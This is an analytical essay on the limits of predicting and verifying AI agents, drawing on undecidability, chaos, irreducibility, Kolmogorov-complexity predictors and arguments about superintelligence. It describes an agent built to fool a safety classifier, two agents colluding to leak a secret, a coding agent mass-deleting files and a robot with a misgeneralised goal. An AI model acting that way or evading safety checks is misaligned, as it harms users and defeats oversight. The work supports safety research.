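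Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes another of their claims, that by Rice's theorem no program can recognise every intelligent machine. Rice's theorem doesn't cover traits that depend on how a machine works, such as a Turing machine's number of internal states, which anyone can count. Fox conjectures that intelligence and morality both depend partly on speed. People would have been less impressed by ChatGPT if it had taken a year to answer each question, and a self-driving bus with one second to avoid a cliff does not act morally if it deliberates for a minute. If Fox is right, Rice's theorem leaves open whether a program could recognise all intelligent or moral machines.

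Fox is right about the theorem but acknowledges that a trait can fall outside it and still be undecidable. For example, a program could receive a text of n letters, run p on x for n steps in a sandbox, and then send "delete everything" if p has halted and "OK" otherwise. This program always finishes, within a time limit that grows only modestly with n. But whether it ever sends "delete everything" depends on whether p ever halts on x, so no checker can determine this for every such program. Fox also accepts that containment is undecidable if it concerns only a machine's outputs, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. Fox's objection therefore doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an agent will ever send a certain message.

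Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no program can check an arbitrary AI model for alignment, which they define as doing what its designers intend. They recommend building systems from parts that provably have the desired property, combining them only through operations that preserve it, and making sure the whole system halts. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it carries out a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If its input has L bits, a checker can in principle try all 2^L inputs. Alternatively, a second program can judge each output as it appears and replace any it rejects with a harmless one.

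Halting is not enough. The program that reads n letters halts on every input, yet no general method can determine whether it is safe on all of them. The exhaustive check works only because the inputs have a limited size. Combining safe parts can also fail. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, if one assistant can read private files but send nothing, and another sends whatever it receives but cannot read the files, they can leak a secret only by working together. Melo and colleagues require operations that preserve the property, so this result doesn't refute their plan, but it suggests that the plan would be hard to carry out. They also say that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned, which is a weaker claim than their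 title suggests.

### Real computers are finite

The halting theorem applies to Turing machines, which have unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker can in principle determine whether a program running on one will halt. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n different states. If it receives no new input and makes no random choices, each state determines the next. If it has not halted after 2^n steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever, so the checker needs to run the program for at most 2^n steps. If messages can arrive from outside, each state has several possible successors, but the checker can still search all the reachable states for one in which the computer sends "delete everything".

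So the question is decidable, but the search is usually infeasible. A memory of 3 bits has 8 possible states, while one of 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a laptop with 16 billion bytes of memory, the number of states has over 38 billion digits.

Checking a finite computer that receives no new input takes only about twice its memory, half for a copy of the computer and half for counting steps, although Melo and colleagues write that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one. The obstacle is how long the check can take. Franco and Gershenson prove that checking safety is "PSPACE-complete" for agents with limits on their running time and on the text and numbers they handle, meaning that the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists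 believe that no fast method exists for all such problems. Many individual cases are still easy, and the proof about the countdown program is equally short for a computer of any size.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the proposal of Melo and colleagues fails even if every system is finite. He accepts that a checker can settle any one finite system by exhaustive search, but says that a general AI needs a guarantee covering all possible finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot showed in 1950 that no program can decide which guarantees of this kind are true. If a program p halts, its whole run fits into a finite table that lists the contents of the memory at each step. A sentence in formal logic can state that a table correctly records p running until it halts. This sentence is true of some finite table exactly when p halts, so a program that could decide which sentences are false of every finite table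 would solve the halting problem.

This result depends on allowing tables of any size, but the owner of a particular computer needs a guarantee only for that computer. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI that rewrites its own code may become a system the original check didn't cover. That is a serious problem if the AI can keep acquiring hardware without limit. But if its memory is fixed, a search through all possible states of that memory would already have included the rewritten code.

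The remaining problem is the amount of computation the search needs. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no fast checker can approve every safe system without ever approving an unsafe one. Engineers can reject any system they cannot check, even though some of those systems may be safe. This is one reason to design systems so that people can check them.

### Language models and agents that use tools

A language model computes each token in a single pass through its network, and that pass always ends. The model could in principle add tokens forever, so the software around it stops the reply after a set number. The content of its reply to a given prompt is therefore decidable, provided the predictor also knows any random numbers the software uses.

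An agent built on such a model runs in a loop. The model requests a tool call, such as running a program or reading a file, the software adds the result to the model's text, and the model makes its next request. Franco and Gershenson show that even a simple loop of this kind can be undecidable. Their "relay" agent receives an input x and has a computer run a program p on x. If p finishes, the agent has the computer run a dangerous program, and then stops. The agent's own rule is trivial, but it does something dangerous for exactly those inputs on which p halts. If p can simulate any other program, identifying these inputs is the halting problem, which no checker can solve in every case.

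Franco and Gershenson also show that for any program that classifies agents as safe or unsafe and always gives an answer, someone can build an agent that the program misclassifies on every input. The agent runs the classifier on its own code. If the result is "safe", it requests a dangerous program, and if "unsafe", a harmless one. But the agent's builder has to know the classifier in advance. A second predictor that knows how the agent works could run the first classifier, reverse the result, and be right about this agent every time.

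Time limits on tools and a cap on rounds make the relay agent decidable, because it can no longer wait indefinitely for p. A tester can then predict what an agent will do in a particular situation by running a copy in a sandbox, though this may take as long as the real run. The copy must receive the same random numbers and the same replies from the outside world, which Yue's small test inbox did not provide.

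## Complex systems and behaviour that cannot be computed ahead of time

A tester can run a copy of a program because a computer can duplicate every bit of it. Nobody can duplicate a person or the weather that exactly, and many writers conclude that such complex systems are unpredictable. They often treat different claims as one. Chaos means that small errors in the starting data grow until they ruin the forecast. Computational irreducibility means that no calculation reaches the result faster than the system itself does. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the stronger claim that no adequate mathematical model of a mind exists.

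A chaotic system can still have a shortcut for computing its later states. One such system starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by ten, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.31415, this gives 0.1415, then 0.415. Any error in the starting number grows tenfold at each step. But to find the result after n steps, you only have to delete the first n digits after the decimal point.

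### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state of a chaotic system with a small error δ. After a time t, the error has grown to about

δ × e^(λt)

Mathematicians call the growth rate λ the Lyapunov exponent. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast horizon is the time T at which δ × e^(λT) = Δ, which gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If λ is 1 per day, errors grow about 2.7-fold every day. For a forecaster who can tolerate an error of 1, the horizon is about 13.8 days with an initial error of 10^-6 and about 20.7 days with an initial error of 10^-9. Instruments a thousand times as precise therefore add only about a week. Doubling the original horizon would require an initial error of 10^-12.

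More intelligence doesn't help much against this kind of growth. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit for weather forecasts at about ten days and gives pinball as a small-scale example. If the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns, neither a person nor a superintelligence can plan the next shot. A superintelligent player could still win by reacting faster or by choosing shots that avoid the most chaotic parts of the table.

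The horizon limits forecasts of the system's detailed state. AI Impacts notes that beyond it, historical averages predict the weather better than a detailed simulation. A forecaster who doesn't know whether it will rain on 20 July can still be confident that July will be warmer than January. Taking new measurements every morning also moves the horizon forward a day, so chaos is a much smaller problem for predicting an agent's next move than for predicting its moves next month.

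### How chaotic brains are

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the brains of living rats and found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 more in the neurons it connects to (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*).

In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues simulated a small piece of rat cortex, the brain's outer layer, with 31,346 neurons. They saved the state of the simulation and resumed it twice, using different random numbers for the noise inside the cells. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as those in unrelated runs. They then used the same noise in both runs, which made the simulation deterministic, and added a single spike to one neuron.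 The runs still diverged completely, though more slowly.

When the same simulated tissue received a signal like those the senses send, its neurons briefly spiked at the same times in every run, to within milliseconds. *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks* (Lajoie, Thivierge and Shea-Brown, 2014) also describes chaotic model networks whose responses to a changing signal vary less than one might expect. So a brain may be chaotic without outside input but much more predictable when it is responding to something in its surroundings.

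Experiments on awake animals show a similar mixture. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to trigger spikes in single neurons of mice. Over roughly the next 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbouring neurons they recorded fired more than usual, but doubling the number of triggered spikes raised the response by only about a fifth. In a follow-up, *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they stimulated up to 16 neurons together.

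These results fit a network near a critical point, where each spike triggers about one further spike on average, so activity neither dies out immediately nor grows out of control. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, point out that triggered and natural spikes spread differently, and that nobody has explained why. The experiments show that a living cortex is very sensitive to small disturbances, but they did not measure a Lyapunov exponent, and the effects they recorded soon faded.

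The clearest evidence of chaos in whole human brains comes from epileptic seizures. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), electrical recordings from the scalp are clearly chaotic during a seizure, when errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, an error one millionth the size of the signal grows as large as the signal after 20 doublings, or six to ten seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise.

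The step from neurons to behaviour is even harder to establish. *Chaos in Humans* argues that some human behaviour is unpredictable, but not all of it. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* describes a plausible case, a moth that hears a hunting bat. At first the moth flies away from the sound. As the bat comes closer, the neurons that control the moth's flight fire more and more erratically, until it tumbles through the air. Its exact path would be very hard to predict, but "it will try to get away" remains a safe property prediction.

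AI Impacts also argues that the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. That may well be true of the individual neurons, but the original and the copy would almost certainly give the same answer if asked their name, because that answer doesn't depend on a few neurons firing differently. Chaos is more likely to matter when a person is undecided, for example between two dishes on a menu.

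### Computational irreducibility

Even a predictor with perfect data may need a long time to calculate the result. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in the 1980s that the only way to find out what most systems will do is to follow every step. He studied this mainly in cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule.

In Wolfram's Rule 30, the new colour of a cell depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Write 1 for black and 0 for white. The new cell is 1 if the left neighbour is 1 and the other two cells are both 0, or if the left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. Starting from a single black cell, which is row 0, the first rows are:

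```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

To reach row 1,000 in this way, a computer has to work out about a million cells. Some other rules have a shortcut. In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. You can know without calculating the earlier rows that row 1,024 has only two black cells, 1,024 places to the left and right of the starting cell. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) saw no such shortcut for Rule 30 or Rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can run any computer program.

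Zwirn and Delahaye make Wolfram's idea precise by defining irreducibility in terms of programs that can compute every row of an automaton. The automaton is irreducible if, to compute any row n, every such program has to pass through data from which a second program can reconstruct each earlier row in far less time than the automaton's best simulation needs per row. The definition concerns programs that work for every row because any single row has a fast program that simply prints the stored answer. Requiring a program to produce exactly the automaton's rows along the way would be too strict, since it could work with a slightly altered version of each row and correct the last one at the end.

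They proved that an irreducible automaton has no substantial shortcut. Suppose the best step-by-step simulation reaches row n in T steps, an average of T/n per row. Any other program that reaches row n can be extended to write out each earlier row as it goes. By the definition, this adds far less than T/n steps per row, and far less than T in total. The extended program is itself a step-by-step simulation, so it cannot be substantially faster than the best one. The original program cannot be either, because the additions took only a negligible part of the extended program's time.

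This theorem describes what follows if a system is irreducible, but it doesn't identify any system that is. In 2011, Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether Rule 30, Rule 110 and even the decimal digits of 2^n are irreducible. Computer scientists had already proved the more general result that some problems require a lot of time. For example, there are functions that a computer can calculate in about n² × (log n)² steps but not in any fixed multiple of n² steps.

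Irreducibility would also not prevent all prediction. It would rule out predicting an agent with much less calculation than the agent itself does, but a predictor with a faster machine, or with an earlier start and the same information, could still succeed. The definition ignores constant factors, so a computer ten times as fast as the one running Rule 30 would still reach row 1,000 in a tenth of the time.

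Part of an irreducible system's behaviour may also be predictable. From row 2 onwards, every row of Rule 30 begins with 110 (black, black, white). The first cell of a new row has white cells to its upper left and directly above it, and a black cell to its upper right, so it becomes black. The second has white to its upper left and black above it, so it also becomes black. The third has black to its upper left and above it, so it becomes white. This proves a property prediction about infinitely many rows, whether or not Rule 30 is irreducible.

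Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that such predictions can cover more than the edge of a pattern. They used coarse-graining: they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a rule for how the blocks change. They found such rules for automata of every type in Wolfram's classification, including one that can run any program. In some cases the coarse rule was easy to predict even though the original automaton appeared to be irreducible.

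Coarse-graining helps only if it preserves what the predictor cares about, such as which files an assistant deletes.

### Does autonomy require unpredictability?

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) claims to prove that every truly autonomous agent is unpredictable from outside. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it has its own internal states, generates actions from its own internal logic, and both senses and changes its surroundings. Azadi argues that such an agent must be able to run any program if it is to achieve arbitrary goals. Some questions about its future are then undecidable, and Azadi concludes that its behaviour is computationally irreducible.

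The proof doesn't support the claim about every autonomous agent. Azadi constructs an agent that has the three features and can run any program, which shows only that some autonomous agents can do this. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers a map, plans its own route and picks up dirt also has all three features, and its owner may find it very predictable. Azadi could reply that the vacuum cleaner can't achieve arbitrary goals, but if those goals include running any program, Azadi would be assuming what the proof is meant to show.

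Undecidability does not imply irreducibility either. A question is typically undecidable because it asks whether something will ever happen, which leaves infinitely many moments to check. A quick way to calculate the agent's state at any given moment would not answer it. For example, if an agent runs arbitrary programs but pauses for a thousand steps after each useful step, a predictor can take a shortcut by skipping the pauses. Whether the agent will ever perform a certain action can still be undecidable.

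Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility also has a problem, because no deterministic program whose running time keeps growing can satisfy it. The definition requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to have at least about as many bits as the process has steps. But the process's own program already turns the input into the output, and it doesn't get longer when it runs for longer. Rule 30, for example, fits into a few lines of code, but computing row 1,000 takes a million updates.

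Azadi also treats the irreducibility of Rule 110 as established, although Cook proved only that it can run any program. Azadi argues that AI systems cannot have genuine agency because they follow algorithms, but every agent in the proofs also follows an algorithm.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal or exceed human intelligence, is mathematically impossible. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep this core argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of the first edition, gives its steps roughly as follows:

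1. To build AGI, engineers would have to reproduce in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
3. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that a computer could run.
4. AGI on a computer is therefore impossible.

The third step matters most for prediction, because if it were true, a computer could not predict a person by modelling that person's mind. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems" such as clockwork, which follow fixed rules and which physicists can study in isolation. Complex systems, such as brains and societies, constantly interact with their surroundings. Their behaviour can depend on the distant past, and averages over time don't describe it well. They also change their own rules and have no fixed list of variables. For example,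 a model of office life from 1970 would have had no variable for the number of unread emails. Landgrebe and Smith argue that past data are never an adequate sample of the future, because new kinds of behaviour can appear at any time.

They don't expect better computers or more data to help. Smith said that overcoming these barriers would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, 2022).

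One reply is that a predictor rarely needs an exact and complete model. The atmosphere is a complex system, and meteorologists ignore nearly everything about its individual molecules, yet their forecasts are useful days ahead. If a system's rules change slowly, a forecaster can keep updating the model, as a traffic service can when drivers' habits change. The 1970 model of office life would have failed eventually, but it could have worked well for years.

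The first step of the argument is doubtful as well. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 review of the book points out that the brain manages much more than intelligence, so it is unclear how many of its processes engineers would need to reproduce. They may not need to reproduce any of them in detail. The review described language models as having mastered grammar and making progress on meaning, but left open whether they would learn how people use language in context. Language models now hold open-ended conversations about almost any subject, which they learned to do from regularities in text, without an exact model of any speaker's brain. Landgrebe and Smith treat the mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so this is strong evidence against their conclusion.

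Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* partly supports Landgrebe and Smith. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all the connections between them, but as of 2023 nobody had simulated its behaviour properly. This shows how hard it is to reproduce even a small nervous system, though biologists can still predict some of the worm's behaviour, such as that it will crawl towards food.

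The reviewer suggests that the argument might work better against AI safety than against AI. People can build complex systems they don't understand, and perhaps nobody can give formal guarantees about how such systems will behave. But a guarantee about one property doesn't always require a model of the whole system. If the assistant's account has no permission to delete files, and the permission system works, the assistant won't delete any through that account, however novel its reasoning. Landgrebe and Smith's argument then supports only a warning that predictors that learn solely from past behaviour may fail without notice in new situations.

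### Running a copy

Chaos limits weather forecasts because δ, the error in the starting data, is never exactly zero, but for software δ can be zero. A copy of a program with exactly the same bits and inputs goes through the same steps as the original, however chaotic those steps are. Irreducibility is no great obstacle either, because a tester can run the copy in advance.

To copy an AI agent, a tester needs the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and all the text the agent will receive, including hidden instructions and notes from earlier sessions. The tester also needs the random seed, the starting number from which the software generates its random choices. If the agent uses tools, the copy needs the same tools and surroundings, such as files, websites and the time of day. For example, the coding agent that deleted 48,218 files would have passed a test in a folder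 without junctions.

The assistant's surroundings also include other people. If the assistant asks the manager which draft to delete, its next action depends on the answer. The tester can copy the assistant but not the manager, so the tester can at best test the copy with several likely answers.

Even a copy of a language model with the same weights, given the same text, may reply differently. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so chance should play no part. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

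The cause was rounding. Computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The server's load can therefore slightly change the calculations behind a reply.

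Such a change usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one is more likely, and the rest of the reply then builds on that token. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Exact prediction failed at this point, but a forecast that the reply would correctly name the city of his birth would have been right every time, because Queens is part of New York City.

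The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies in a separate test with a smaller model. Results can still differ between chip types and software versions, so a tester has to match those too.

If the original will use random numbers that the tester cannot know, the tester can run many copies with different seeds and count how often each behaviour occurs. Suppose 1,000 copies of the assistant receive the same request and none of them deletes the wrong file. The tester can then be about 95% confident that the chance of this mistake is below 0.3%, but only in that situation. A longer prompt or a fuller folder needs new runs, and no tester can try every situation. Unlike the proof about Rule 30,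 the runs don't provide a reason that applies to other cases.

The tester also has to know the situation in advance. A tester can run a copy of an email agent on today's inbox to see how the agent would handle it, but can't do the same with next week's messages because they haven't been written yet.

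## Whether a simpler mind can predict a more complex one

A copy is as complex as the agent it copies. People usually want a simpler predictor, such as a rule of thumb or a small monitoring program. They also often have to predict agents that know more or think faster than they do. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that a mind can fully explain only things less complex than itself. If he was right, people can never fully explain one another, let alone a more complex AI system.

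### Hayek on explanation and patterns

Hayek's argument begins with a machine that sorts rods by length. Each rod has only one length, but the machine has to be able to respond in many different ways. If it sorts objects by ten yes-or-no properties, it has to distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 kinds. Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of properties that matter, and the machine's complexity by the number of kinds it can distinguish. On this measure, the machine is always more complex than the things it sorts. He regarded explanation as sorting on a larger scale, because a model has to represent how each part of a thing would behave in many situations, including ones that never arise. He concluded that a brain would have to be more complex than itself to explain itself fully.

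Hayek's argument is weak because the number of different results a device can give is a poor measure of its complexity. A kitchen scale can show thousands of different weights, but it is much simpler than a cat it weighs. Hayek's counting does support the narrower conclusion that a brain, which has a limited number of possible states, cannot store a complete description of itself and still have room for anything else. This resembles Demski and Garrabrant's point about an agent that is smaller than its world.

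Hayek also accepted that people who understood the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that predicts how a brain will act. He compared this to building a calculator that solves problems nobody has solved before. His limit therefore applies only to a mind that works without such a machine.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek described what people can still predict when they cannot know the details. He imagined a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can collect those facts. A spectator who knows the rules of various games can still soon tell which one the players are playing and what kinds of action to expect. Hayek called these pattern predictions. They are property predictions about a whole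 system, and he insisted that observation can prove them false.

Hayek thought the main obstacle was missing facts. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on his method, adds that a theory may be too incomplete to yield a full explanation even from complete data. Engineers who study a language model are often in this position. They can read all its weights, but they have no theory for predicting from them what the model will do.

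### How complex a predictor has to be

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, is a more useful measure than Hayek's. A million zeros have a low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list would reproduce it. Switching programming languages changes the figure by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two.

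Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), used this measure to work out how complex a predictor has to be. He considered programs that produce an endless sequence of bits, which could record, for example, whether an assistant deletes (1) or keeps (0) each file it finds. The predictor is also a program, with unlimited time, memory and data. It sees all the earlier bits before predicting the next one, and it has learned to predict the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The sequence does not react to the predictor, unlike an opponent who learns about the predictor during a game.

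Legg first shows that every such sequence has a predictor about as simple as itself. Take the shortest program q that produces the sequence. The predictor counts the bits so far, runs q until it has produced one more, and states that bit. It is never wrong, and it consists of q plus a few fixed instructions. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, p for the predictor and ω for the sequence, then

K(p) < K(ω) + c

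where c is the same for every sequence. So an exact predictor doesn't have to be noticeably more complex than its target, though somebody has to find q or an equivalent program.

A simple predictor can also learn sequences far more complex than itself. Legg's proof uses a predictor that always outputs 0. If a sequence starts with a million random bits and then continues with zeros forever, its complexity is about a million bits, but the predictor makes no mistakes after the random part.

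A slightly more sophisticated predictor can learn any sequence that keeps repeating the same block. It looks for the shortest block that, when repeated, matches everything so far, and predicts that the repetition will continue. If the block consists of a million random bits, the predictor will eventually be right every time, although its own program might fit on a page. In the same way, an employee with an elaborate weekly routine is predictable to anyone who recorded what that employee did last week.

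The repeat-finder's program is short, but it has to keep a record of a million bits. If a predictor is right about everything from now on, its program and record together are enough to generate the rest of the sequence, so together they can't be much simpler than the part they generate. Hayek's claim is therefore partly right, because exact prediction of complex behaviour takes a lot of information, but the predictor can collect that information by watching.

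Legg then shows that every predictor is wrong at every step on some sequence. To construct it, run the predictor with no record and write down the opposite of its prediction. Then run the predictor on that one bit, write down the opposite again, and so on. Suppose the repeat-finder states 0 when it has no record yet:

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
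| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1000 | 1 | 0 |

The only block that fits is always the whole record, which begins with 1. The repeat-finder therefore always predicts another 1, and the next bit is always 0. The resulting sequence is a 1 followed by endless zeros. It is about as simple as a sequence can be, and a predictor that always answers 0 makes only one mistake on it. Letting the repeat-finder ignore an irregular beginning would improve it, but the same construction would then produce another sequence that the improved version gets wrong.

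The program that generates the defeating sequence is the predictor plus an instruction to flip each bit it predicts, so the sequence is more complex than the predictor by at most a fixed constant. Legg points out that even if the predictor tosses coins, the sequence can always continue with the bit the predictor is less likely to output, so the predictor does no better than guessing.

This gives a minimum size for powerful predictors. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of n or less. It fails on the sequence built by reversing it, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. Since the sequence is at most c more complex than the predictor,

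K(p) > n − c

A predictor close to this minimum exists. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and makes the same prediction as one whose output matches the record. Some of these programs get stuck forever, and the predictor has no general way to tell which, so its builder has to supply a count of those that don't. That count takes about n bits. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a fixed amount of code.

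Beyond a certain n, however, nobody could prove that a given program is such a predictor. If there were a proof, a short program could search through all possible proofs and output the first program proved to be one. That predictor would then have a description shorter than the minimum, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms this limit is at an n of around 1,000.

### What this means for real agents

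A complex agent can still be predictable. If a language model with billions of weights refuses every request for a certain file, a predictor that always answers "it will refuse" is right about all of those requests. Legg's minimum applies to a predictor that has to learn all sequences up to some complexity, and an employer or a safety tester rarely needs one that general.

The minimum also depends on sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After seeing n bits, this program runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It then predicts the next bit using the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the bits seen so far. Since 2^100 is more than 10^30, no real agent spends that many steps on its hundredth decision. A short predictor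 could therefore in principle learn any real agent whose actions form such a sequence.

After only 100 bits of the record, this predictor would need about 6 × 10^60 steps, which is too many to run in practice. It also can't find the agent's program until the record is at least as many bits long as that program, which for a large AI model would mean many billions of recorded decisions.

Simple agents can also defeat predictors that have to finish in a reasonable time. Reversing a bit takes almost no time, so, as Legg notes, the proof also works when complexity includes computing time. A predictor that needs one second per forecast fails on a sequence that takes barely more than a second per bit to generate. An agent that can query the predictor over the internet doesn't need its own copy, and can be as simple as Ismael's light box.

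### Predicting someone smarter

Legg's theorems concern complexity, and an agent can be complex without being intelligent. Yampolskiy offers a proof about intelligence. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

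Yampolskiy's claim that a less intelligent mind cannot exactly predict all of a superintelligence's decisions is probably true of people who work without a computer's help. Predicting 99% of the decisions would not contradict the claim, though. Many may be easy to predict, since even a superintelligent assistant would presumably answer "4" if asked to add 2 and 2. Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical forecasts can be better than chance.

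The proof also treats intelligence as a single quantity that anyone who produces the right decisions must have. A tester who runs a copy of a chess engine can know its next move without being good at chess. Someone who spends a year working out what an AI system decided in a second may reach the same decision, but few people would call the two equally intelligent.

Yampolskiy suggests estimating how surprising an agent will be from the gap in intelligence between agent and predictor. This can mislead. A chess program that picks legal moves at random has no skill, but no grandmaster can predict its moves. Yampolskiy would call that noise and distinguish it from the surprises of intelligence. But he also quotes the claim that an AI system less competent than people could still surprise them by searching among options that people have trouble with.

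His conclusion that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible goes further than the proof, because safety often depends on property predictions. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the website Arbital, gives an example. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and knock the board over. The novice can know this without being as intelligent as the program.

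How far such knowledge extends depends on how well people understand the agent's surroundings. Yampolskiy also quotes the argument that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, because chemists know the relevant laws very precisely. Human psychology is much less well understood, so a very intelligent agent might find ways of influencing people that nobody has thought of. It is therefore much safer to predict that an AI system will not break the laws of chemistry than that it will not talk anyone into helping it.

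### Naming the winner

The idea behind Yampolskiy's proof is associated with the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who described the trouble writers have with minds greater than their own. *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could have played at least as well by making the same moves. The principle does not cover simple games such as noughts and crosses, which any adult can learn to play perfectly and therefore as well as any machine.

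Deep Blue's programmers therefore had to approve its design without being able to work out its moves in their heads. The same is true of an AI system that designs a more capable successor and, to a lesser extent, of a company that hires a specialist because nobody else there can do the work.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* develops the more hopeful side of this idea by comparing Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster. A weak player would guess the same next move for both, so believing that Kasparov is stronger changes only the player's forecast of the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point with the chess engine Stockfish 17, whose victory over an ordinary player is easy to predict.

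You can predict that Stockfish will beat you at chess without knowing which moves it will make. Suppose you write down odds for each of its possible moves, and a second opponent chooses moves at random according to your odds. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Stockfish and might well beat the random player. If Stockfish makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realised, while an unlikely move by the random player is probably a blunder.

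Chess ratings express such forecasts in numbers. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the Elo formula gives that player an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. As the gap widens, the result becomes more certain, even though the weaker player finds the stronger one's moves harder to guess.

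The formula needs no information about the moves, but it does need accurate ratings of both players' skill, which are estimated from past games. It also assumes that both players want to win. A grandmaster who wants a nervous child to enjoy the game may lose on purpose, using their skill to make the loss convincing.

### When nobody knows the goal

A predictor can learn from the rules of chess what a chess engine is trying to achieve, but no such rules exist for a general AI system. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting an AI system from its goal is often circular. If we say that rabbits want carrots only because they tend to eat them, we have to know the behaviour before we know the goal.

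An AI system's trainers may be wrong about what goal it acquired in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers think it has learned to solve labyrinths, but when it gets some red paint, it starts painting the ground. Engineers could avoid the problem by writing the goal into the system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as a fantasy for the kinds of system most likely to reach general intelligence.

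A tester can partly escape this circularity by inferring a goal from behaviour in some situations and using it to predict behaviour in others. People usually learn what their colleagues want this way. But the method can fail, as it does with the robot, whose record in the labyrinth fits both "reach the red square" and "make the ground red". Only a test with paint would have distinguished these goals.

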